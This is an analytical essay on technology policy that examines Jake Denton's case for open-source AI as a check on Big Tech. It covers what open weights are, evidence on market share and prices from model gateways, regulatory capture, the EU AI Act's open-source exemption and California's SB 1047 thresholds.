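# Jake Denton's case for open-source AI as a check on Big Tech and on regulatory capture

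## Who Jake Denton is and what he means by open-source AI

Jake Denton is an American technology policy writer who argued in four short opinion articles, published in 2023 and 2024, that the United States should protect open-source AI. The term roughly means AI systems that anyone may download, study, change and share. Developers of closed models, by contrast, keep them on their own servers and let people use them only through a website or programming interface. Denton wrote the articles as a research associate at the Tech Policy Center of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. He argued that closed AI would give a handful of large companies too much power, that the safety rules legislators were then considering would help those same companies, and that openness would help the United States compete with China better than secrecy would. In February 2025 he became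 chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and, along with the Justice Department, antitrust law.

### From Heritage to the FTC

Before he turned to AI, Denton criticized the big internet companies and the Chinese government. His author page, the Heritage Foundation's *Jake Denton*, lists pieces from late 2022 on banning TikTok, on a Republican lawsuit over alleged censorship by Google, and on Apple's position between Elon Musk's Twitter and the Chinese app WeChat. He was early in his career, having graduated from American University in 2021, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief*. According to the same report, he told Fox News in July 2023 that Congress should pass AI legislation, though his later articles are easy to misread as opposing all rules.

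At the FTC he replaced Stephanie Nguyen, who was appointed when Lina Khan was chair. The new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had complained about Big Tech's dominance but also warned regulators against impeding American innovation, so Denton's views fitted reasonably well. The job is advisory. The Office of Technology supports the agency's investigations and counsels the commissioners on policy, but the commissioners make the decisions.

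Denton no longer holds the post. The programme for the FTC's *The Attention Economy Workshop* (2025) lists him as chief technology officer on a 4 June 2025 panel about protecting children online. By 5 December 2025, the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025) showed Ian Mason as acting head of the Office of Technology, and the office's FTC web page lists Mason as acting chief technology officer. When and why Denton left is unclear.

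Denton has held stakes in both the firms he criticises and the one whose model he commends. His financial disclosure, which appears in ProPublica's *Jake J. Denton*, lists stakes of between $1,001 and $15,000 each in Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and sales of all five on 11 March 2025. They were among some thirty holdings, nearly all of the same small size, in what looks like an ordinary diversified portfolio.

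### The four articles

The earliest article is Frederick and Denton (2023), *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI*, which Fox News published in October 2023, when Kara Frederick was director of the Tech Policy Center. Responding to President Biden's vow to work with America's competitors on AI, Frederick and Denton argue that the United States should write the rules for AI itself, because cooperation would let the Chinese Communist Party help write them. They bring up openness only late in the article, as one of three recommendations. They want the government to assert itself in international standards bodies, American companies to commit to "open sourcing elements of their AI technologies" so that outsiders can find and fix potential malicious uses, and Congress to promote explainable AI, meaning methods that show how an algorithm arrived at its output.

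Their example for the recommendation to companies is GPT-2, a language model whose smaller version OpenAI released in 2019. It is a slightly odd precedent, because OpenAI released the small version first out of fear that the large one would be misused, and held the large one back until November of that year. GPT-2 is therefore a good example of a cautious, staged release, which does fit the word "elements". The recommendation is much more modest than the requests Denton made a few months later.

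In March 2024 the online magazine Compact published *Big Tech's A.I. Power Grab*, an article Denton devoted to openness in AI. Elon Musk had just sued OpenAI, arguing that the company had betrayed its founding mission when it turned from a nonprofit champion of open source into a business. Commenting on the suit, Denton argued that closed AI concentrates power in a few firms, which then gain influence over every business that relies on their models. He ranked this danger above the "speculative risk of a sentient superintelligence". He thought lawmakers, business leaders and citizens should all support open and transparent development, but he proposed no particular law.

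Denton (2024) then turned to regulation in *The U.S. Shouldn't Go the Way of Europe on AI*, published in *The European Conservative* in May 2024. He was responding to a new partnership between the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that study the risks of advanced models. He argues that Western governments are using safety as a cover for control over what AI systems may say and do, and that Congress should protect open-source development from rules like those in the European Union's AI Act.

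The last article, *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024), appeared in Compact in June, about three weeks after the California Senate passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models. Denton argued that the bill would help powerful firms stifle competition, whatever its sponsor intended. He called this danger "corporate capture", but it is usually called regulatory capture, which means that regulation comes to serve the firms it governs.

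The articles are less hostile to regulation than they sound. They fairly consistently favor rules for harmful uses, some disclosure for closed models, and as little regulation as possible for open ones. Frederick and Denton wanted "appropriate guardrails". In the European piece, Denton accepted that a law may reasonably demand more transparency from certain models that private companies develop, but he objected to applying the same scrutiny to open-source projects. In the California piece, he suggested that lawmakers regulate how people use a model rather than its size or power, and gave privacy violations as his example of a specific risk.

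These four pieces appear to be all that Denton has said in public about open models. The summary of *The Tech Trajectory* (The American Mind, July 2023) discusses Big Tech as a challenge to self-government and mentions neither AI nor open source. Radio America's *Breaking Down The Big Tech Policy Battle*, an interview from the same period, covered the regulation of Big Tech, Twitter's name change and competition with China. No statement on open models from his time at the FTC or afterwards has come to light, so it is unclear whether he changed his mind in office.

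### What a developer can release

In his March 2024 article for Compact, Denton defined open sourcing as "the practice of publicly sharing source code" and gave Linux, Firefox and Android as successes. (Android is only partly open, because Google publishes the core system but keeps its own apps and app store proprietary.) The definition works well for ordinary software, because anyone who has the source code, the text that programmers write, can build a working copy of the program and find and fix its bugs.

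It works badly for a language model. The code needed to run one may be only a few hundred lines long, and it determines almost nothing about the model's behaviour. The behaviour depends on the weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. The weights depend on the training data. A developer could publish every line of the code that runs the model and still leave outsiders without a working model. This is the root of what the programmer Willison (2024), in *The Future of Open Source and AI*, called the "ongoing debate" over applying the term to language models.

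Four things are therefore worth keeping apart.

The weights are the most immediately useful part. Anyone with the weights and a little code can run the model offline on their own hardware. They don't have to send anyone their data, and the developer can't change the model or cut off access. In a November 2026 post, Willison writes about running Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model with 27 billion weights, on a laptop. Outsiders can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a new task, and measure what happens inside it as it runs. But they can't simply read the weights to find out what the model learned from.

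Training code records how the developer prepared the data, ordered it for training, and adjusted the weights in response to it. It is separate from the code that runs a finished model. With the training code, the data and enough computing power, another team can repeat the training or vary it to test which choice caused which behaviour.

Some checks are best done on the training data itself. A researcher can search it for copyrighted books, a political slant, or questions from a test on which the model later scored suspiciously well.

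The licence determines what people may legally do with the material a developer releases. The developer can publish a model's weights online and either forbid commercial use or allow any use.

Closed, open-weight and fully open models differ in how many of these things the developer releases. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is closed. Meta's Llama 3, the newest Llama model when Denton wrote his June 2024 article, is open-weight. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle that set out to publish everything, released the fully open OLMo in February 2024.

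| | GPT-4 (closed) | Llama 3 (open-weight) | OLMo 7B (fully open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Private | Public | Public, with snapshots from during training |
| Training code | Private | Private | Public |
| Training data | Private | Private; Meta gives the size (about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments) and a general description | Public, about 3 trillion tokens |
| Legal terms | Terms of service for paying and free users | Meta's own licence, with limits on use | Apache 2.0 for weights and code, a standard licence that permits nearly any use |
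| What an outsider can do | Send questions and read answers | Run, adapt and probe the model | All of that, and also inspect the data and repeat the training |

### Whether LLaMA counts

Denton treats Meta's LLaMA as open source without quite calling it that. In the California article, he credits "open-source innovation" with the most groundbreaking recent advances, and a few sentences later offers LLaMA as a newer project that shows "the potential of open collaboration". In the European article, he explicitly says that Mistral, a French company, offers an "open-source foundational model". Mistral had released weights under the Apache licence, but not the data used to train them.

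The Open Source Initiative would accept neither Llama 3 nor Mistral's early models as open source. This nonprofit has maintained the standard definition of open-source software for over 25 years, and in October 2024 it published a definition for AI. Under it, a system is open source if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama 3 does not meet the requirements for training code or data information. Its licence also falls short, since Meta bans certain uses and requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Mistral's early models have a licence that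 meets the definition, but they also fall short on training code and data information.

The definition appeared four months after Denton's last article, so he could not have consulted it. But the Open Source Initiative had already raised the objection in July 2023, when it said that the licence of Llama 2, the previous version, was not open source. That licence discriminated among users and uses, which the older definition of open-source software forbids.

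Some critics think the new definition is too generous. In a podcast that accompanied The Nation's *The Corruption of Open Source* (2024), the technology critic who writes as tante objected that it does not require openness about training data. That is a little too strong, because the developer must describe the data in detail and say where others can get whatever is obtainable. But the developer need not release the data, and a description is a poor substitute for someone who wants to search for a particular book. The defence of this compromise is that hospital records and copyrighted text may be legal to train on but illegal to republish, so a stricter rule would exclude whole classes of useful models. Some people also dispute the need for any definition. In the Open Source Initiative's *A candid conversation on The Changelog Podcast about defining Open Source AI*, the group's representative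 recounts having to defend the idea of having one.

None of this matters much for parts of Denton's case. A startup that wants to build a product on Llama 3 needs the weights and permission to sell the result, and it has both. The 700-million-user clause restricts only very large companies, which Denton would presumably not mind.

Releasing only a model's weights would not resolve Denton's complaint about secrecy. In Compact he wrote about Google's chatbot Gemini, which in early 2024 would not produce images of white people, and said that nobody could trace such biases without transparency about training data, algorithms and decision-making. Google attributed the failure to how it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people. An outsider with only the finished weights could have confirmed the bias, and perhaps removed it, without learning how it arose. Denton's argument here supports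 a model like OLMo, and LLaMA falls almost as far short of his standard as Gemini does.

### The argument as three claims

Denton doesn't set his argument out in steps, but it contains three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that openness checks market power, because small teams that can build on a freely available model do not have to rent one from Microsoft or Google. Releasing the weights under a permissive licence is nearly enough for this. The second is that safety rules can entrench established firms, because reporting duties and government oversight weigh most on developers with little money. A rule could have this effect even if nobody ever released a model openly. The third is that openness serves national security, because outside experts find and fix faults in open models and because technology that spreads from America carries American values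 with it. Each additional component released makes the experts' work easier, but it is equally available to developers in China.

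## Whether open models limit the power of large AI firms

Denton made his fullest case that openness checks market power in *Big Tech's A.I. Power Grab*, his March 2024 article for Compact. As a set of premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A business that adopts a closed model lets the supplier decide what the model will and won't write.
2. People outside the supplier can't inspect the model, so they can't trace its biases.
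3. Only a few companies supply such models, so those companies gain influence over everyone else's business.
4. Small firms can build on open models instead, without depending on those companies.

Denton didn't spell out the fourth premise until June, in his article on California's SB 1047. His case for openness depends on that premise, because the first three show at most that closed models are dangerous when few firms sell them. Fierce competition among ten closed suppliers would also reduce that danger, but Denton doesn't consider this remedy.

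Denton cites two 2023 surveys to show how far AI suppliers' influence could reach. McKinsey found that a third of organizations used generative AI, and the Conference Board found that 56 percent of workers used it on the job. Neither figure is evidence that a supplier has steered its customers.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and Musk's lawsuit

Denton's main example is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit committed to openness, restructured in 2019 to take investors' money, and received $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023. By June 2024 he was calling it "effectively a subsidiary" of Microsoft. That description looks less accurate since OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, which left Microsoft with about 27 percent, a large stake but well short of control. OpenAI gave a different explanation for its move away from openness. In a February 2023 statement quoted by Chatham House, a foreign policy institute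 in London, the company said "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness" and presented its new policy as a way to share access safely. Critics doubted that safety was the whole reason.

Denton quotes a remark by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, which he took from Musk's complaint. Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, Microsoft would still have the intellectual property rights, the people, the compute and the data: "We are below them, above them, around them." Denton thinks this reveals the motive behind closed AI, but Nadella probably meant it as reassurance. He was speaking in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, when Microsoft's customers had good reason to wonder whether the product would survive. The remark does show how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft. But if OpenAI had published its weights, outsiders would have gained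 only a share of the intellectual property, and Microsoft would have kept its staff, chips and data.

Musk withdrew the original suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August. A jury rejected his $150 billion case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict has little bearing on Denton's argument, because OpenAI could be too powerful even if it owes Musk nothing.

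### What Gemini's weights would have revealed

In February 2024, users found that Gemini avoided drawing white people even where the result was absurd, such as in pictures of German soldiers of the Second World War. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people about three weeks after introducing it. Denton adds that Gemini defended pedophilia and argued that Musk was worse than Hitler. The claim about Musk is an exaggeration, because in the most widely circulated answer Gemini declined to say which of the two had harmed society more.

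If Google had published the weights, outsiders could have narrowed down the cause of the bias with a test that users of a closed service can't run. The bias could have come from the training data, later tuning, or system instructions, which are text that a developer adds to each request before the model processes it. The effects of training data and tuning are mixed together in the weights, but the instructions are separate, so an outsider could have run the model without them and looked at the pictures. If white people appeared normally, the fault lay in the instructions or the surrounding software, and if they didn't, it lay in the training data or tuning.

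Some of the transparency Denton wants doesn't require open weights. Anthropic has published the system instructions for its Claude apps since August 2024 while keeping its models closed. Developers who release weights rarely disclose the rest. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for.

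The example is also evidence against Denton's statement that a closed model's influence is "virtually impossible to detect". Ordinary users detected Gemini's bias within weeks by typing requests. His worry is fair for subtler bias, such as in how a model ranks job applications, which would be much harder to detect from outside.

### How dependent customers are

A supplier can change a closed model while customers rely on it. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI changing its GPT-3.5 API, which forced costly migrations on hundreds of applications. The article argues that this kind of lock-in keeps developers with closed suppliers.

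The best evidence against strong lock-in comes from Vercel, a web hosting company. Its gateway sends applications' requests to many developers' models, and Vercel publishes monthly statistics. Changing models there takes one line of code, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Between June and July 2026, three-quarters of the busier teams shifted at least a tenth of their usage from one model to another. Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that by November, models on the gateway had a half-life of about six weeks.

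In June 2026, export controls took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the gateway for three weeks. When it came back, daily use returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it, so the earlier customers had apparently found alternatives. A firm with the weights on its own machines would not have needed an alternative. The episode therefore supports Denton's point about dependence, but it also shows how easily customers can leave.

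Vercel sells easy switching, and its customers are probably readier to switch than most. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes a post in which Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, concedes that many programming tools still need adapting before they work with any model. Even so, Denton's image of a Trojan horse seems too strong, because a business that dislikes Gemini's politics can leave for another supplier, open or closed.

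### Building without the giants

On 10 July 2024, four months after the Compact article, the FTC posted *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*, written by staff in its Office of Technology, which Denton later led. The post largely agreed with him. Drawing on the history of open-source software, it suggested that open weights could encourage innovation and competition, widen consumer choice and reduce costs. It covered risks as well as benefits, as Jung noted in *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting*.

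Two weeks later Lina Khan, who was then chair of the FTC and not an ally of the Heritage Foundation, told an audience of startup founders that open-weight models could "liberate startups from the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers". Bloomberg Government quoted the remark in *FTC's Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024). Khan was more guarded in the full speech, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator*, saying that the cost of talent, computing power and data had already given the biggest companies an advantage, and that open weights would fulfil their promise only under certain conditions.

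That cost makes open models different from other open-source software. A volunteer with a laptop can improve Linux but can't train a leading language model. Widder, Whittaker and West base their critique on this difference in *Open (For Business)* (2023) and their *Nature* article *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They examine the chips, cloud services, data, labor and software tools that a large AI system needs. Other people can reuse and extend a published model, but training a comparable one from scratch, or serving it to millions of users, still takes resources that only a few companies own.

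They also argue that openness can strengthen those companies. Outsiders who build on Meta's model test and improve it for free, and Meta can fold their work into its own products. A startup that runs an open model may well rent the machines from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. (Three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings.)

The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, was similarly doubtful in July 2024. It thought open weights were unlikely to change the advanced-model industry much, because of limits such as access to computing power. Meta expected to own 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds.

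Denton's own example shows that a startup using an open model can still depend on a large firm. He writes that LLaMA often rivals closed models "at a fraction of the computational cost". This is true for a startup because Meta has already done the training, which took about 6.4 million hours of chip time for the larger of the first two Llama 3 models. That saves the startup an enormous amount of computing, but it can't make the next model itself and has to rely on Meta to do so.

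The critique by Widder, Whittaker and West is less convincing about running models than about training them. Several young companies now sell hosting for open models. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, reports that one of them, Fireworks, says it processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models that customers have adapted. Meta's latest open model runs on two desktop computers.

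### Lower prices and more choice

The most quoted figures suggest that few customers choose the cheaper open models. Brookings reported in January 2026 that closed models had about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue. The numbers come from a paper by Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech, who found that closed models' prices were six times higher on average (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Open models had about 90 percent of closed models' performance at release. Conffab's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* reports that moving demand to the best-value models would save roughly $25 billion a year.

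Nagle and Yue's figures come from OpenRouter, a service for switching between models, and cover May to September 2025. According to MIT Sloan, OpenRouter accounts for only about 1 percent of world spending on running models. Nagle thinks its users are more willing than most to try open models, so the closed share elsewhere was probably even higher.

The usage figure is also out of date. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models had less than 10 percent of tokens in December 2025 and then grew very quickly:

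| Month (2026) | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The figures up to July come from Vercel, and Vaughan-Nichols reports those for August. Open models' share of tokens has since passed 70 percent, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026), published in October. Open models have also overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter.

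Users have saved money by switching to cheaper models, and the closed labs didn't have to cut their prices. The average price per token on the gateway fell 13.6 percent in July and, according to Kitson (2026) in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, another 23.2 percent in August. July's entire fall came from teams moving to cheaper models, some of them closed, like OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano. If everyone had kept June's mix of models, the average would have stayed about the same.

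Patience (2026) goes further in *Edition 15*, arguing that open models don't need to win market share to set the price, because they limit what anyone else can charge. That is plausible for routine work, but the effect is hard to see at the expensive end of the market in the July figures. The average price of Anthropic's tokens rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times everyone else's, partly because the expensive Fable 5 had returned.

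The likely reason is that open models are good but arrive later than closed models of similar capability. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a standard index of capability, at 60 percent of the price. The top four models were closed and the next four were open. The lag was about four months. Mozilla campaigns for open software and has some interest in reporting a small gap, but even its figures show one, and some customers evidently pay a great deal to avoid the wait.

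### Whether the largest firms lost power

Lower prices for users don't necessarily reduce the power of the leading firms, and the evidence for Denton is much weaker on this point. In July, Anthropic received 65 percent of the spending on Vercel's gateway while handling 30 percent of the tokens. The four largest closed labs together received 89 percent of the spending, down from at least 93 percent in every earlier month of the year.

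Closed models lost market share in July, but their revenue still grew because total spending rose 37 percent. If they had about 96 percent of June's spending and 91.4 percent of July's, their revenue rose by roughly 30 percent (1.37 × 0.914 / 0.96 ≈ 1.3).

Google's loss of customers to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with open-weight models, is the best evidence for Denton's argument. Between April and July, Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40 percent to 11 percent, while DeepSeek's rose from less than 1 percent to a quarter. But DeepSeek mostly took customers for cheap work, and almost none of the spending Google lost went to DeepSeek.

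Anthropic is another poor fit for Denton's account. He treats closed AI and Big Tech as nearly the same thing, but Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and became the highest-earning company on the gateway by selling access to closed models. It also took billions of dollars from Amazon and Google as it grew, which is closer to what Widder and his colleagues would predict.

Lambert, who compiles these measurements, calls them "incredibly imprecise". A gateway's figures leave out everyone who runs a model on their own hardware, as well as chat subscriptions and direct contracts, from which closed labs earn a lot. In June, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

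### Who supplies the open models

LLaMA, which Denton presents as a rival to Big Tech, was developed by Meta, itself a Big Tech company. Meta could afford to give it away because, as Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024, selling access to models wasn't its business. The release hurt OpenAI and Google but did not weaken Meta's hold on social media and advertising.

Meta now publishes the weights of only some of its models. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, its first model to match those of the leading labs, and kept the weights private. Patience reports that three days later it published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Mistral had similarly withheld the weights of Mistral Large in early 2024, a few months before Denton cited the company as an example of an open-source developer.

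Chinese companies have become major suppliers of open models. Vercel's July figures for open weights cover only four labs, all Chinese (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so they leave out American open models. Databricks, a data company that tracks what thousands of businesses run, names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (another name for Z.ai) as the three suppliers in its open-weight charts of November 2026. This supports Denton's case on market power, since none of these companies belongs to Microsoft or Google. But American startups now rely on Chinese companies' willingness to keep publishing models, which is surely not the independence Denton wanted.

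No developer can take back weights that people have already downloaded, a protection that no closed service offers. But that protection weakens as newer models replace older ones. In July, 81 percent of the gateway's tokens went to models that hadn't been available there six months earlier. If Meta and the Chinese labs stopped publishing models, small firms would keep the ones they have, but within a year or so many would probably be renting from the closed labs again for their hardest work.

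## Whether AI safety rules protect the leading firms

Denton's second claim, that safety rules can shield the largest AI firms from competition, would matter even if open models did little to check those firms. The theory behind it is usually credited to George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist, and his 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Stigler argued that an industry with enough political influence will seek regulation, because the state can do things for it that the firms can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start up since the board was created in 1938. Incumbents tend to win such contests because they are few and each has a lot at stake, while the people who lose are scattered and some potential competitors don't exist yet.

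A safety rule can protect the leading firms through cost alone. If testing, paperwork and lawyers cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while one with $20 million would spend 25 percent. Licensing is harsher on newcomers, because the government can refuse or delay even those that can afford to comply.

Denton argues that AI safety rules would entrench the tech giants, whatever the rules' sponsors intended. Whether he is right depends on who has to comply. He also sees "the hidden hand of Big Tech" behind many AI bills, a separate claim that depends on who lobbied for them.

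### Altman's licence

The suspicion that AI safety rules protect the leading firms dates largely from 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences. That same week, the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity responded with *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*. The group argued that OpenAI could easily afford a licensing regime, while a promising startup would have a reason to stay small enough to avoid the costs. Fortune (2024) reported that many people had distrusted Altman's request.

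Altman also told the senators that new laws shouldn't slow down small companies or open-source projects. A licence for only the most capable systems would have exempted nearly every startup in 2023. But it would still have applied to any company about to catch up with OpenAI, the kind of competitor a leading firm has most reason to fear.

Congress never created the agency. The industry had the senators' attention, though. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the subcommittee's six AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented technology companies. But they didn't all want licences. At Altman's hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which is close to Denton's position.

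### What the lobbying figure counts

In his European article, Denton wrote that AI-related lobbying rose by 185 percent in 2023, largely because a handful of tech giants wanted "anticompetitive, licensing-based approaches". The figure is accurate, but it measures the number of organizations lobbying, not their spending. OpenSecrets, which tracks political spending, found that about 450 organizations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before, according to IT World Canada's *Lobbying hits new records amidst discussions about AI*. Henshall (2024) points out in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* that nobody knows how much they spent on AI in particular. The $957 million often cited with the 185 percent includes lobbying on other subjects.

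The near-tripling in the number of organizations lobbying on AI is weak evidence about the few largest firms. Public Citizen's *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations* counted individual lobbyists instead, and found that 80 percent worked for industries outside tech, such as finance, health care and defense.

The figure also doesn't show what anyone lobbied for, and other reporting suggests it was not licences. Henshall found that companies that publicly welcomed regulation tended to favor permissive or voluntary rules in private meetings. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that lobbyists cited the lack of any AI legislation as a sign of their success.

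### Open models under the EU's AI Act

Denton's main complaint about the European Union's AI Act, that it fails to separate open models from closed ones, is wrong. The version that the European Parliament passed in March 2024, two months before his article, contained an exemption for open models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and supply information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts developers from both duties if they publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

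Denton is right, however, that large open models can lose this protection. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", whose developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. Denton calls the criteria vague, which is a reasonable description of the European Commission's power to designate other models it considers comparably capable, but not of the compute threshold.

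The exemption also doesn't cover every model that people call "open source". Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence that caps the number of users doesn't qualify, so Llama's 700-million-user clause rules it out.

Denton cites warnings from Siemens, Carrefour, Renault and Airbus as evidence of the damage. Their executives signed an open letter objecting to a draft in June 2023, about six months before negotiators settled the final rules for general-purpose models.

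### Who SB 1047 would have covered

Denton called SB 1047's compute threshold arbitrary and thought its reporting duties would unduly burden "developers with meager resources". He described the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state office, as a Leviathan with power over companies of any size. He also rejected the bill's premise that large or powerful models are inherently dangerous.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 5 June and then before the Assembly, covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. An earlier draft had also covered models that performed about as well as one above the compute threshold. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that critics worried this would eventually catch small, efficient models. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's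 sponsor, removed that provision. Denton acknowledged both changes but thought them insufficient.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released six weeks after Denton's article, is a good test of how far the bill reached. The standard estimate of training compute, which *UberWeb* (2026) applies to a range of open models, is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is a count of operations per parameter per token. Running the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

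6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

Meta's own figure, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is 3.8 × 10^25.

| Test | Threshold | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 operations | Over, by nearly four times |
| SB 1047, compute | 10^26 operations | Under, at less than 40 percent |
| SB 1047, cost of computing | $100 million | Probably over, but uncertain |

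The cost of training Meta's model depends on the price of chip time. The 2025 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford, put the cost at $170 million, according to Visual Capitalist's *Charted*. Meta reported about 31 million hours of chip time, so the estimate implies roughly $5.50 an hour. At $2.50, which some cloud companies were charging for the same chip in 2024, the total would be about $77 million. The bill would not have covered the model at either price, even though it was the largest open-weight model of its day, because a model had to cross both thresholds and this one missed the other. The same index put Mistral Large at $41 million, well below the cost threshold.

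Denton gave the threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, which measures a machine's speed rather than the total computation it performs. A machine that fast would finish training Llama 3.1 405B in less than half a second. The mistake is common (the legal blog Inside Global Tech also made it), and the bill did contain a per-second figure, but for computing clusters. The mistake has little effect on Denton's argument.

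The two thresholds weaken that argument far more. A developer with meager resources can't spend $100 million on computing for one model, so it would have had nothing to report. A startup that built an application on someone else's model did not count as a developer. Companies above both thresholds generally had to certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Those duties are a real burden, but the companies assessed their own models and did not need a licence or official approval for a release.

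Denton's worry about the Frontier Model Division is better founded. Only the attorney general could have sued, but developers of covered models without an exemption would have had to implement the division's guidance, so the division would in effect have written some of the rules. It could also have charged those developers fees.

Denton leaves out the parts of the bill that favored smaller competitors. Developers selling access to covered models would have had to publish uniform prices and avoid anticompetitive conduct. The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the legislature funded it. A committee would have advised on tax credits for open-source developers whose models fell below the bill's thresholds.

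### Responsibility for modified copies

Other critics found a more serious problem for open models, which Denton didn't raise. The developer of a covered model that had no exemption had to take reasonable safeguards before release to stop people from making a modified version that someone then used to cause mass casualties or comparable harm. The developer's tests had to account for outside experts fine-tuning the model to bring out dangerous abilities.

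A closed developer can try to comply with safety rules by monitoring customers and refusing suspicious fine-tuning requests, but a developer that has published its model's weights can't do either. If no known method makes safeguards survive fine-tuning, the cautious choice is to keep a sufficiently capable model closed. Meta argued that fear of liability for other people's uses would discourage open releases, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

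The legislature reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The June text limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, and treated a model as new if someone fine-tuned it with more than a quarter of the original computing power. For Llama 3.1 405B, that quarter would have been about 10^25 operations, far more than an ordinary startup uses. The later version set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024). The original developer remained responsible for models fine-tuned below that threshold.

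In the podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed whether the bill amounted to a ban on advanced open models. Dean Ball, a policy researcher on the panel, credited the drafters with relaxing the shutdown rule but couldn't see how open versions of much more capable models could comply.

This supports a better argument than the one Denton made. The bill could have hurt even small firms it didn't cover, because they could lose the free models they build on. But it would have directly harmed Meta, one of the giants he thought it would help.

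### Who wanted SB 1047

Most of Big Tech opposed SB 1047, which casts doubt on the claim that the bill favored those companies. Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers letters against it. OpenAI (2024) also opposed it, arguing that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models and that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation. The bill's co-sponsors included Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI's harms.

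The leading developers were not unanimous. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Its letter called the burden feasible "for companies like ours", which fits Denton's case, but also noted that the bill largely exempted smaller players, which counts against it. Anthropic had also objected to the Frontier Model Division, but by then the legislature had dropped it and moved some of its powers elsewhere. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was a well-funded new entrant, also supported the bill, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*.

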